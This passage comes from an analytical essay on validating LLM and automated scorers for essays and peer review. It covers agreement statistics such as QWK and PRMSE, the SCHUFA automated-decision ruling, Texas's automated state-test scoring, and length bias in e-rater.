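Scalability and low cost are reasons to want an LLM judge, but they don't support any of Kane's inferences. Scale also makes some errors worse. If an LLM used nationwide marks down essays for semicolons, it affects every essay in the country, while a human rater with the same bias affects only one pile.

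Moving from judging chatbots to judging people creates a further problem. Someone who compares two chatbots on thousands of answers can tolerate many wrong verdicts if the errors mostly cancel out. A student or an author gets only one verdict, and an opposite error in someone else's does not correct it.

Peer review is a good example because researchers are now studying LLM scores as an aid to it. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, October 2026) compared LLM scores with human ones on 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Each paper had three to five human reviews. Four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5 mini) scored papers with a standard prompt, and DeepSeek also scored all of them with nine other prompts.

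For each paper $i$, let $A_i$ be the LLM's overall rating from 1 to 10 and $\bar{H}_i$ the average human rating. Qin and colleagues calculated

$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (A_i - \bar{H}_i), \qquad \text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |A_i - \bar{H}_i|.$$

In the mean gap, scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low. In the mean absolute error they do not. A third measure, rank correlation, compares only the order of the papers, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relationship. These are the results for five of DeepSeek's prompts:

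| Prompt | Mean gap | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and review form only | +1.46 | 1.58 | 0.377 |
| Standard review | +1.33 | 1.46 | 0.423 |
| Critical review | +0.75 | 1.12 | 0.403 |
| With guidance for area chairs | +0.20 | 0.94 | 0.387 |
| With past score patterns and an instruction to mark down | +0.05 | 0.96 | 0.321 |

Area chairs are the senior reviewers who oversee decisions on papers, and their guidance included choosing the lower rating when undecided. This guidance brought DeepSeek's scores down to about the human level but hardly changed the order of the papers. The last prompt told DeepSeek to form a rating and then usually lower it by about a point. With that prompt, its average score was within 0.05 points of the human reviewers' average, but its ordering was the worst of all ten prompts. A vendor could truthfully advertise that close match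 in averages while selling the version that is worst at telling strong papers from weak ones.

This is why adding a cut-off to a ranking is risky. Suppose a conference uses DeepSeek's scores with the first prompt to decide which papers humans should read first. Only the order matters, so it does no harm that DeepSeek scored 87% of the papers above their human average. The next year the conference receives too many submissions, and the organisers reject every paper scoring below 6 without a human reading it. Now a 6 from DeepSeek has to mean what a 6 means on the review form, a part of the scoring inference that the organisers never had to check. Lowering the scores to match the human average would improve the level but leave the order just as weak, so many papers would still be on the wrong side of the cut-off.

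Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard, because they disagree with each other. Reviewers of the same paper differed by an average of 1.40 points, compared with 1.83 between DeepSeek and individual reviewers with the first prompt. But DeepSeek did not use all the information in the papers. Qin and colleagues also trained a model based on SciBERT, a much smaller language model for scientific text, to predict the human ratings. On papers it had not trained on, its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.607, well above DeepSeek's with any prompt. It may have done better only because it learned the habits of ICLR reviewers. All four LLMs are also smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, which might do better.

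Some errors depended on the type of paper. Even after Qin and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to match the overall average and spread of the human scores, all four models scored learning theory papers 0.36 to 0.62 points too low, so a single cut-off would put theorists at a disadvantage. The LLMs also scored the third of papers with the longest titles 0.74 to 0.91 points higher, relative to their human ratings, than the third with the shortest, after adjustment for the text and other characteristics. Titles reflect content, so this doesn't prove that lengthening a title would raise a score.

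The conference might hope to remove such errors by averaging several LLMs. If each model's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and those of any two models have correlation $r$, the variance of the error in an average of $k$ models is

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

If the correlation between models' errors were $r = 0.6$, a value chosen only for illustration, averaging five models would leave 68% of the variance of a single model's error, and adding more models could not bring it below 60%. All four LLMs in the study shared the patterns for titles and learning theory, so their errors are not independent.

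### When someone else relies on the number

Organisations also pass scores on to others. A scholarship fund might ask the college for its placement scores and turn down applicants with a 3. At best, the college had evidence about who benefits from a preparatory course, and that evidence doesn't support the fund's decision inference, which is about who should get money. It may also be unclear who should explain the result to a rejected applicant, since the college made no decision about scholarships and the fund doesn't know how the LLM arrived at the 3.

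The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed a similar situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023). The case concerns SCHUFA, a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. It does this by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

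Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU, saw that SCHUFA's position would leave a gap. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender could not, because it lacked that information.

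In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a score. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court worried that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by treating the score as only preparation. The Court also noted that the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient.

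The ruling may also apply to companies that sell essay scores or supply employers with applicant scores. The GDPR's examples of automated decisions include online recruiting without human intervention. But the judgment is about a credit agency and the probability that someone will repay, and a court would have to decide whether an LLM's rating of an essay is similar enough. The ruling also concerns who owes people explanations and safeguards, and a score could be a poor basis for a decision even when those requirements are met.

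### Whether reviewers follow the score they see

How strongly people draw on a score is partly an empirical question. The CJEU's "almost all cases" is evidence that the lender's refusals followed low scores, but it doesn't show how often a loan officer would have reached the same conclusion without the score. It also concerns loans, and people reading an essay or a research paper might behave differently. Qin and colleagues did not show the LLM scores to any reviewer, so their results cannot settle the question. They call for studies of whether seeing a score improves human decisions and how people respond when they disagree with it.

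Such a study could have reviewers score a paper, see the LLM's score, and then revise their own. If $H_0$ is the reviewer's first score, $A$ the LLM's and $H_1$ the revised one, the weight that the reviewer gives to the LLM is

$$w = \frac{H_1 - H_0}{A - H_0}$$

whenever the first two scores differ. A reviewer who starts at 5, sees a 3 and moves to 4 has given it a weight of 0.5. That could be quite sensible if the LLM is usually right, so the study should also include some scores that the researchers know to be wrong. Reviewers who move just as far towards those are deferring to the LLM rather than learning from it. Many reviewers would see the score before they start reading, and then there is no $H_0$. In that case researchers would need to compare them with a randomly chosen group who never see it.

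Even if reviewers gave a weight of only 0.5 to scores that were 1.46 points too high on average, like those from DeepSeek's first prompt, they would raise their own ratings by an average of 0.73 points. They would also halve the gap between their ratings and the LLM's on every paper, without either becoming more accurate. This undermines the scoring inference, because the human rating is no longer independent evidence about the paper. It also means that agreement figures improve as reviewers pay less attention. A human check like the one on the GRE therefore needs raters who score the essay before they see the software's score. If a university shows its staff the LLM's score first, a 95% agreement rate does not show that they read the essays.

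## What agreement with human raters shows and leaves out

Testing agencies usually defend an automated scorer by comparing it with human raters. The raters and the software score the same essays independently, and an analyst calculates how closely their scores match. A close match supports the scoring inference, since software that often differs from trained raters is probably not applying the rubric as they do. But the usual statistics average over all the essays, including those nowhere near a cut score.

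### The statistics and their thresholds

Let $H_i$ be the human score for essay $i$, $M_i$ the machine's score, and $N$ the number of essays. Exact agreement is the share of essays with identical scores:

$$\text{exact agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[M_i = H_i].$$

The exact agreement rate treats a 3 in place of a 4 the same as a 1 in place of a 4, and it includes matches that happen by chance. If human raters give 80% of essays a 3, a program that prints 3 every time has 80% agreement.

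Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects both faults:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j,k}(j-k)^2\,O_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k}(j-k)^2\,E_{jk}}.$$

Here $O_{jk}$ is the share of essays that got a $j$ from the human and a $k$ from the machine. $E_{jk}$ is the share we would expect if the human and the machine each gave every score as often as they actually did, but their scores were unrelated. Squaring the difference makes a two-point error count four times as much as a one-point error. The program that prints only 3s has a QWK of 0.

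The standardized mean difference (SMD) measures whether the machine is more lenient or more severe overall:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{M} - \bar{H}}{s},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the human scores or a pooled value for both sets.

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) allows for mistakes by the human raters. If a great many trained raters scored the same essay, their average would be what specialists call its true score, $T$. Then

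$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\text{Var}(T)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the machine predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than giving every essay the average score. Nobody collects hundreds of ratings per essay, but analysts can estimate how much raters err from a sample of essays with two ratings each, then subtract that error from the gap between machine and human scores. A true score is only the average opinion of raters, so if they all overrate long essays, the true scores of those essays will be too high.

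The most widely used thresholds come from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans. The standardized mean difference between machine and human scores should be within 0.15 of zero. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that the reasoning behind 0.70 is that its square is about a half, so the machine accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores. The threshold is not directly connected to how many students a school can accept putting in the wrong course.

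### Two scorers with the same figures

Suppose human raters correctly score 100 essays, with 25 essays at each of the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4. Scorers A and B each match the humans on 90 essays. On the other ten, A raises 2s to 3, while B raises five 1s to 2 and five 3s to 4.

Both scorers get ten essays wrong by one point, so both have 90% exact agreement and an average squared difference of 0.1. With unrelated scores the average squared difference would be 2.5, which makes the QWK

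$$1 - \frac{0.1}{2.5} = 0.96.$$

Both scorers raise the mean from 2.5 to 2.6, which gives an SMD of 0.09 with a standard deviation of about 1.12. The human scores here are the true scores and have a variance of 1.25, so even the PRMSE is the same for both scorers, at $1 - 0.1/1.25 = 0.92$. Either scorer would comfortably meet the 2012 thresholds.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 90% | 90% |
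| QWK | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SMD | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Students wrongly passed if the pass mark is 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Students wrongly passed if the pass mark is 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Students wrongly passed if the pass mark is 4 | 0 | 5 |

With a pass mark of 3, scorer A passes 60 students instead of 50, including 40% of those whose essays deserved a 2, while scorer B makes no wrong decisions. With a pass mark of 2 or 4, scorer A is the better choice. A buyer can't tell from the four statistics which scorer to choose, because none of the statistics depends on the pass mark.

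A scorer with a better SMD can make worse decisions. Scorer C raises five 2s to 3 and lowers five 3s to 2. It has the same exact agreement and QWK as the others, and its SMD is a perfect 0 because its errors cancel out. With a pass mark of 3, it makes ten wrong decisions, five of which fail students who should have passed. If a wrongly denied diploma again counts four times as much as a wrongly awarded one, scorer C's weighted error total is $5 \times 4 + 5 = 25$, compared with 10 for scorer A.

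QWK also depends on how varied the essays are. If the humans had given 50 essays a 2 and 50 a 3, and the machine again raised ten 2s to 3, exact agreement would still be 90% but QWK would be 0.80. A vendor that tests its scorer on essays of widely varying quality will report a higher QWK than a college will find among applicants who all write at about the same level.

### How the thresholds fare when researchers spoil the scores

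Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item whose machine scores had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, which would normally be good enough for use, but a PRMSE of 0.25. They warn that the rules of thumb for the older statistics may not apply to PRMSE, and they ran a simulation to find out what different PRMSE values would mean for students.

The researchers used data from 11,532 schoolchildren who took an English test that helps determine who needs extra language teaching. On one writing task, the machine's scores were nearly perfect, with a PRMSE of 0.986. The researchers made these scores worse in controlled ways, by adding random noise, shifting them all upwards or widening their spread. After each change, they recalculated the students' overall written language scores and placed them in one of four proficiency levels.

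In one version, the researchers added enough noise to the machine scores to lower the PRMSE to 0.70. QWK was still 0.74, less than 0.10 below human-human agreement if the raters' correlation of 0.82 is used for comparison, and the average score had barely changed. The noisy scores would therefore have met the 2012 thresholds. On a shortened test of 16 items, they placed 3.3% of students in a different level than human scoring did, compared with 1.2% for the original machine scores. Among 11,532 students, that is about 376 instead of 137, even though the task supplied less than 9% of the possible points, compared with all of them when a single essay decides a diploma.

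The type of error mattered as well as its size. Stretching the scores gave a PRMSE of 0.678, and shifting them upwards by more than half a standard deviation gave 0.661. On the short test, 98.7% of students stayed in the same level as under human scoring when the scores were stretched, but only 92.2% did when the scores were shifted. The shift moved many students out of the lowest level, where they might have qualified for more help. An SMD check would have detected the shift, so it is worth reporting several statistics.

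Casabianca and colleagues suggest 0.70 as a minimum for PRMSE, unless other evidence supports the scores. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they want testers to consider how much the item contributes to the total and what is at stake for the test taker. On the shortest test, they saw some effect on scores even at 0.98.

Their formula also shows how PRMSE can reward pulling scores towards the middle. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between machine scores and true scores, $s_M$ and $s_T$ their standard deviations, and $\mu_M$ and $\mu_T$ their means. Then

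$$\text{PRMSE} = \rho^2 - \left(\rho - \frac{s_M}{s_T}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\mu_M - \mu_T}{s_T}\right)^2.$$

The middle term disappears when $s_M = \rho\,s_T$, so an imperfect scorer gets its best PRMSE when its scores are less spread out than the true scores. If $\rho = 0.8$, an essay whose true score is two standard deviations above the mean would get a score only 1.28 above it on average. This keeps the total error small but is bad for the strongest writers if a scholarship depends on top scores.

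### An early GPT-4 against e-rater

Casabianca and colleagues' ETS study of GPT-4, presented in 2024 and posted online in January 2025, used an early version of the model and is now mainly of historical interest. It remains useful because trained human raters and e-rater had scored the same essays. On all three tests, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters less than e-rater did.

| Test | Responses | QWK, GPT-4 and human | QWK, e-rater and human |
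|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 569 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis Core (trainee teachers) | 357 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL | 246 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The comparison favours e-rater somewhat, since ETS had fitted it to human scores and GPT-4 was given none. GPT-4 also compressed the scale. On the GRE and Praxis, its median score was one point above the human score for essays rated 1, 2 or 3, and one point below it for essays rated 6. The median e-rater score matched the human score at every level except 6.

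On the TOEFL essays, e-rater and GPT-4 had fairly similar agreement with human raters, with QWKs of 0.60 and 0.55, but they gave the same score to only half of the essays. E-rater gave 54.5% of the essays a 4 or 5, while GPT-4 gave 37.4% a 4 or 5. If a university had required a 4 on this essay alone, switching from e-rater to GPT-4 would have cut the number of successful applicants by almost a third, which a buyer could not have guessed from the QWKs.

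One TOEFL result looks much better for GPT-4. Among 123 essays with two human ratings, the two humans' scores correlated at 0.70, but GPT-4's scores correlated with the second human's at 0.79. It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4 was a better rater than the first human. A less exciting explanation is that a single human rating contains a lot of random error. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.70 and their errors are independent, even a machine that always gave the true score would correlate with one rater at only

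$$\sqrt{0.70} \approx 0.84.$$

GPT-4 could therefore beat the first rater just by being more consistent. The average of GPT-4's and e-rater's scores reached 0.84, right at this ceiling. But a correlation of 0.79 from 123 essays has a 95% interval of about 0.71 to 0.85. In a larger set of 339 TOEFL essays, GPT-4 correlated with a human rating at 0.61, below e-rater's 0.67. On Praxis essays with two ratings, GPT-4 reached only 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the humans. Casabianca and colleagues point out that strong agreement does not show that the machine agrees for appropriate reasons.

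### Scorers in 2026

Newer models still show the compression. In the OpRaise study, a Cambridge-led team had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 real undergraduate essays from three British universities. The essays came from 87 assignments and included coursework, take-home exams and supervised exams, according to 张 (2026) in the Chinese newspaper article *AI与人*. The researchers tried different instructions. In some cases, they supplied full marking criteria and the expected distribution of marks, and asked for an explanation of each criterion before the mark. Accuracy was still only 35% to 65%, and about half of the marks matched the degree class experts had awarded.

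The models were closest to human markers between 50 and 60 on the British scale. On average, they marked an essay that deserved 75 a few points too low and one that deserved 50 a few points too high. A first-class mark usually starts at 70, so an error of a few points can drop a strong essay into a lower class. The best LLM scorers may now do better, as Claude Fable 5.1 did on Rangel and Davalos's small sample of school essays.

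Other reports from 2026 describe larger gaps between AI and human marks. IT之家's *卡迪夫大学新研究：AI尚无法像人类教师一样可靠地批改作业* (2026) describes a study by Cardiff and Melbourne universities in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays. DoNews' *研究显示AI批改学生论文可靠性不足* (2026) puts the largest gap in average marks at 16.1 points and the largest gap for one essay at 40, but a language model wrote that summary, so the numbers need checking against the study. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a paper in which AI tools typically gave higher average marks than humans. The AI marks could still be bunched in the middle, because a scorer that pulls marks towards the centre will raise the average of a weak class, though it will lower that of a strong one.

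Differences in severity between models can matter even if the models rank answers almost identically. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen each score 996 short science answers three times. The models judged five aspects of each answer, such as whether it contradicted the reference answer, and these judgments were averaged into a score from 0 to 4. Scores from different models correlated at about 0.90 or higher, and mean scores ranged from 1.99 for Qianwen, the most severe model, to 2.16 for GPT, the most lenient.

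With a pass mark of 3, GPT passed 69% of the answers that the dataset labels correct, and Qianwen passed 50%. The published rates imply that about 250 answers were correct, of which GPT passed about 173 and Qianwen about 125. Qianwen also wrongly passed fewer incorrect answers, about 44 compared with GPT's 77. A school that switched from one to the other would change its pass standard, even if it kept the pass mark at 3.

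An LLM judge's errors can also go mostly in one direction, as Zhu (2026) found with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu built short answers from known statements, so the correct verdicts did not depend on human raters. The model checked each answer for ten required elements. It credited 10.4% of the missing elements but overlooked only 0.1% of those present. On the 180 answers with usable output, its totals correlated with the correct totals at 0.92. Its pass or fail decisions were right for 96.1% of answers with a pass mark of four elements and 90.0% with a pass mark of six. Neither percentage shows that nearly all the wrong decisions must have been undeserved passes, which for a safety qualification would be much worse than undeserved fails.

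### Repeated runs and new versions

When the OpRaise team submitted the same essay at different times, the marks hardly changed. That is good for fairness between students who submit on different days, but the marks could still be consistently wrong.

Zhao and Li's results show why a single reliability figure can mislead. They calculated an intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between answers with the variation between runs. For the average of three runs, it was 0.977 for GPT, 0.992 for DeepSeek and 0.981 for Qianwen, close to a perfect 1. Yet two runs of GPT gave the same score to only 36% of answers, compared with 72% for DeepSeek and 41% for Qianwen. The correlation was high because some answers were excellent and others irrelevant, so a typical change of 0.24 points between GPT's runs was small compared with the differences between answers. Exact matches are also harder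 to get on this scale than on one of whole numbers, because scores move in steps of 0.2. But for an answer scoring close to 3, a change of 0.2 points could decide whether it passes.

Some of this variation depends on the model and how people run it. In Casabianca and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned Llama model was perfectly consistent, unlike GPT-4. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers can also keep using the same version, while one that rents access may have to change versions when the vendor withdraws the old one.

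There is much less evidence on how scores change between versions of the same model than on how they change between repeated runs. Agreement figures can stay the same after an update even when individual scores change. If the old version scores like scorer A and the new one like scorer B, exact agreement, QWK and SMD all stay the same, but 20 of the 100 essays get a different score. With a pass mark of 3, ten students who passed under the old version would fail under the new one.

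ETS's human scoring programmes use a method called trend scoring for this problem, and Casabianca and colleagues recommend it for LLMs. The tester keeps a fixed set of responses and has them scored again in each period. Since the responses are the same, any change in their scores comes from the scorer, not from a different group of students. The tester could then measure how far the average moves and count how many responses cross the pass mark.

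### Nearly ten million responses in Texas

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives detailed figures for an automated scorer in use. The report covers 9,690,388 written responses to the state's reading and language arts tests, from grade 3 to high school. Unlike a prompted LLM, the scorer, ASE, is trained on human scores. It uses features of meaning and of writing quality, such as spelling and sentence variety.

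Cambium Assessment, which developed ASE, first trained it on responses from earlier tests and field trials. After students took the 2024 test, Cambium retrained ASE on a sample of the new responses and rescored everything. For each essay question, Cambium built one model to predict the first human rater's score and another to predict the second's, then combined the predictions. Essays received up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions such as grammar.

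ASE scored every response, but the system also sent some to people. It chose about 10% at random to check how well ASE was working. It also sent responses with unusual features, such as many unfamiliar words, and responses where a separate model predicted that ASE was least likely to match a human score. The human score then replaced ASE's. People decided 28.2% of the scores, and ASE alone decided the other 71.8%, or almost seven million.

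For short answers, the agency allowed exact agreement between engine and human to fall up to 5.25 percentage points below human-human agreement. It took its QWK and SMD limits from the 2012 framework. For total essay scores, which have no equivalent human-human comparison, it required a QWK of at least 0.70 and an SMD within 0.15.

All 24 questions met these criteria on the random sample. On short answers, the engine matched the final human score 87.1% of the time on average, and two humans matched each other 84.8% of the time. Essay QWKs ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. The agency concludes that the scoring was accurate, reliable and fair, and also reports agreement for separate groups of students.

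These are good results for an engine at this scale, but the comparison with humans makes the engine look slightly better than it is. For short answers, the agency compared ASE's score with a final human score, after an expert had settled any disagreement between two raters. The human-human figure compares two raters' original scores. The developers also took their retraining data from the random sample, so roughly a quarter of its short answers had helped to train the final engine. In a smaller set that they kept out of training, one grade 10 question missed the limit for exact agreement, with the engine's rate 7.1 points below the humans'.

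Many individual essay scores also differed from the human totals, despite the high QWKs. ASE matched the human total exactly on 49% to 61% of essays, depending on the question and the trait. On the grade 6 essay, 12.9% of its scores for ideas were at least two points away from the human total on a scale of 0 to 6. QWK was still 0.88 because most differences were small compared with the wide spread of scores.

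ASE automatically gave a 0 to essays of eight words or fewer, about 4.7% of the total, and to those that mostly copied the passage or the question, about 3.9%. No human checked these roughly 275,000 essays, and the agency left such responses out of its agreement statistics. Most of them probably deserved a 0, but the published QWKs are not evidence that they did.

The routing picked out hard cases. The engine agreed with the final human score on only 72.5% of the short answers that the system flagged as doubtful. But human raters had trouble with flagged responses too. On the grade 10 essay, two raters gave the same conventions score to only 48% of the flagged essays, so sending an essay to a person does not guarantee the student an accurate score.

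The agency's validation covers only scores. It does not compare the number of students at each performance level with the number there would have been if humans had scored everything, or examine what happened to students or teaching after the change. Requests for rescoring could reveal some individual mistakes, but they are not part of this validation. The Texas figures are therefore evidence for the scoring inference, but not for any decision about diplomas.

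### When the human scores are the problem

Poor human scoring can make a machine look either worse or better than it is. Random errors by raters lower the QWK of even a perfect machine, but they also make it easier to pass a test that compares the machine with humans. Two Texas raters scoring conventions on the grade 6 essay had a QWK of 0.67. Under the rule that allows a machine's QWK to be up to 0.10 lower than the humans', a machine with a QWK of 0.57 would pass. The same machine might fail if the state trained its raters better.

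Removing difficult essays distorts agreement in a different way. The Texas retraining data consisted mainly of responses on which both raters agreed, and the agency acknowledges that this inflated human-human agreement. For conventions on the same grade 6 essay, the QWK between humans was 0.78 in the developers' held-out set from these data, compared with 0.67 in the full random sample. Borderline essays are the ones raters disagree about, so leaving them out makes the agreement test least informative near the pass mark.

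Researchers can also compute reliability from an LLM judge's scores without human labels. One statistic for this, KR-20, measures how consistently the parts of a test separate strong answers from weak ones. Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In a simulation that held the judge's error rate fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20 therefore can't show whether the judge is scoring accurately, and a low value may only mean that the answers are about equally good.

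Instructions that force raters to choose one score when two seem reasonable cause problems even if the raters are careful. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from random error because a rater who reconsidered an essay might still find both scores defensible.

An essay on the border between pass and fail shows what a forced choice conceals. Let $p$ be the share of raters who would accept only a pass, $b$ the share who would accept either result, and $f$ the share of this second group who choose a pass if they have to pick one. The share of passes that the tester sees is

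$$p + fb.$$

If this comes to 50%, half of the raters may insist on a pass and the other half on a fail ($p = 0.5$, $b = 0$), in which case half object to passing the student. Or every rater may accept either answer and choose as if by coin toss ($p = 0$, $b = 1$, $f = 0.5$), in which case nobody objects. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no number of forced choices can distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when more than one answer seems right.

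Requiring raters to choose a single score can lead a tester to choose the wrong LLM. Suppose human raters and two LLMs would all accept either a 3 or a 4 for a set of essays. If the humans tend to choose 4 when they must pick one, an LLM that also chooses 4 will appear excellent and one that chooses 3 will appear useless, even though the two LLMs agree about the essays.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary was accurate or a comment toxic. The LLM that agreed most with forced-choice ratings, in which each person must pick one option, sometimes performed as much as 30% worse than the LLM chosen by the researchers' method, which considers every rating a person would accept. On the toxicity task, the best model ranked seventh out of eight by agreement with forced-choice ratings.

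These numbers depend on assumptions about what else the human raters would have accepted. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the other acceptable answers and tried a range of possibilities. The models are also old, and none of the tasks involved student essays. The size of the effect could be quite different in a school, though teachers who mark essays also have to choose between a high 3 and a low 4.

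The simplest remedy is to tell raters and the LLM what to do when undecided, as the area chair guidance in Qin and colleagues' study did. Raters can also list every score they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both a single score and such a list for only 100 items recovered most of the benefit. A state could then decide openly whether an essay that raters would accept as either a 3 or a 4 should earn the diploma, instead of letting the result depend on which score its raters or software tend to choose.

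## Features that move the score without being part of the skill

An automated scorer can agree with human raters by measuring something that usually accompanies the quality they look for, without measuring the quality itself. Essay length is the best-known example. In their 2006 article on the second version of ETS's e-rater, Attali and Burstein acknowledge that a program that considers only length can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, but they say such a system is clearly "not valid."

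### How e-rater turns an essay into a score

The 2006 version of e-rater calculates ten features.

| Feature | What the program calculates |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Errors or stylistic faults of each kind, divided by the number of words |
| Organization | How close the essay comes to a pattern of introduction, three supported main points and conclusion |
| Development | Average length of those parts |
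| Vocabulary | How rare the words are |
| Word length | Average number of letters per word |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | How closely the essay's words match those in earlier essays at each score, and in the best ones |

The program combines these features in a weighted sum. Developers usually fit the weights to human scores by regression, although experts can set them by judgment. In Attali and Burstein's models, fitted to more than 25,000 essays, organization and development generally had the largest weights. The two topic-vocabulary features, the only ones that depend on the essay's subject, had 15% of the weight on average.

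A regression gives weight to any feature that helps with prediction. Students who read a lot probably know more long words and also argue better, so word length can get a positive weight even though replacing "use" with "utilize" doesn't improve an essay. Because the weights describe differences among essays written in the ordinary way, they don't show whether changing one feature alone would make an essay better.

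Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, describe an experiment in which Isaac Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. The e-rater score stayed the same for 80 to 90% of the essays. This is fairly reassuring about the influence of vocabulary, but the other 10 to 20% got a different score although their arguments hadn't changed.

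### The dispute over length

ETS tried to keep length out of e-rater's features. A long essay has more room for mistakes, so the program divides the number of errors by the number of words. But many essays have no errors of a given kind, which makes the statistics awkward, so the program first adds 1 to every count. As a result, an error-free essay of 400 words gets an error rate of 1/400, a quarter of the 1/100 rate for an error-free essay of 100 words.

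Organization and development bring in length more directly. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, objects that the first mostly counts the parts of an essay and the second measures how long they are. Multiplied together, these give

$$\text{number of parts} \times \text{average words per part} = \text{words in the essay}.$$

The match isn't exact, because e-rater gives no credit for main points after the third. Still, Perelman cites a 2008 study in which two ETS researchers found they could replace both features with the word count.

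Perelman also compared essays that students wrote under different time limits, using College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and writing tests at MIT. Length accounted for 40 to 60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63 to 0.77. It accounted for about 20% when they had an hour and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. In untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, it accounted for 1.7%. Perelman concludes that length dominates when students have to write quickly about something they may never have thought about, which rarely happens outside tests.

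These figures come from different tests taken by different students, so time may not explain the whole decline. A word limit also makes essays more alike in length, which lowers the correlation regardless of what the raters value. A better study would give similar students different amounts of time on the same topic. But the figures suggest that the problem begins with the test and its human raters, and that software fitted to their scores reproduces it.

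The testing companies reply that good writers produce more in the time available. Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, describe a natural link between writing well and writing at length in a timed test, and say that scoring models often pick up this link. They add that a long essay should not get a high score if it is incoherent and full of errors.

Either side can explain a correlation between length and scores. Suppose the companies are entirely right, so that skill affects both length and scores and length has no effect of its own. In a simple linear model, the correlation between length and scores is then

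$$r_{\text{length, score}} = r_{\text{skill, length}} \times r_{\text{skill, score}}.$$

In the school essays that Rangel and Davalos used, human scores correlated with length at 0.73. If length were related to scores only through skill, skill and length would have to correlate at 0.73 or more, since no correlation can exceed 1. That is a strong relationship to assume among children in grades 6 to 10, especially as some fluent writers are concise. But nobody can check it without a measure of writing skill that doesn't reward length.

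If a scorer can still distinguish strong essays from weak ones when all of them are 350 words long, it must be using something besides length. Rangel and Davalos similarly adjusted for length statistically, and the median correlation between LLM and human scores fell from 0.53 to 0.36. The remaining correlation means the LLMs detected something besides word count that the human raters valued.

However, such a comparison can't show that length has no effect. To test this, someone has to edit the essays, for example by adding a paragraph that repeats earlier points, and have different raters score the two versions without knowing about the edit. If the longer version gets a higher score, the raters are rewarding length itself. The software can then score the same two versions.

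### When adding length improves agreement

LLM scorers may depend less on length than human raters do. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the median open-weight model's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with essay length, compared with 0.73 for the human scores. The model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points higher than humans did and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. This difference may not hold for LLM scorers in general, since all the essays came from one collection of American school writing. Rangel and Davalos also note that earlier research found that LLM judges preferred long answers.

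By the usual standard, the LLMs' weaker response to length counts as an error. After learning from 100 human-scored essays how length relates to scores, a program that only counted words reached a QWK of 0.688. The best open-weight LLM reached 0.604 without any such calibration. Combining length with the average of the three best LLMs raised QWK to 0.758, comfortably above the 0.70 threshold. One of the fitted formulas was

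$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,\bar{m} + 1.39\,\ln(\text{words}),$$

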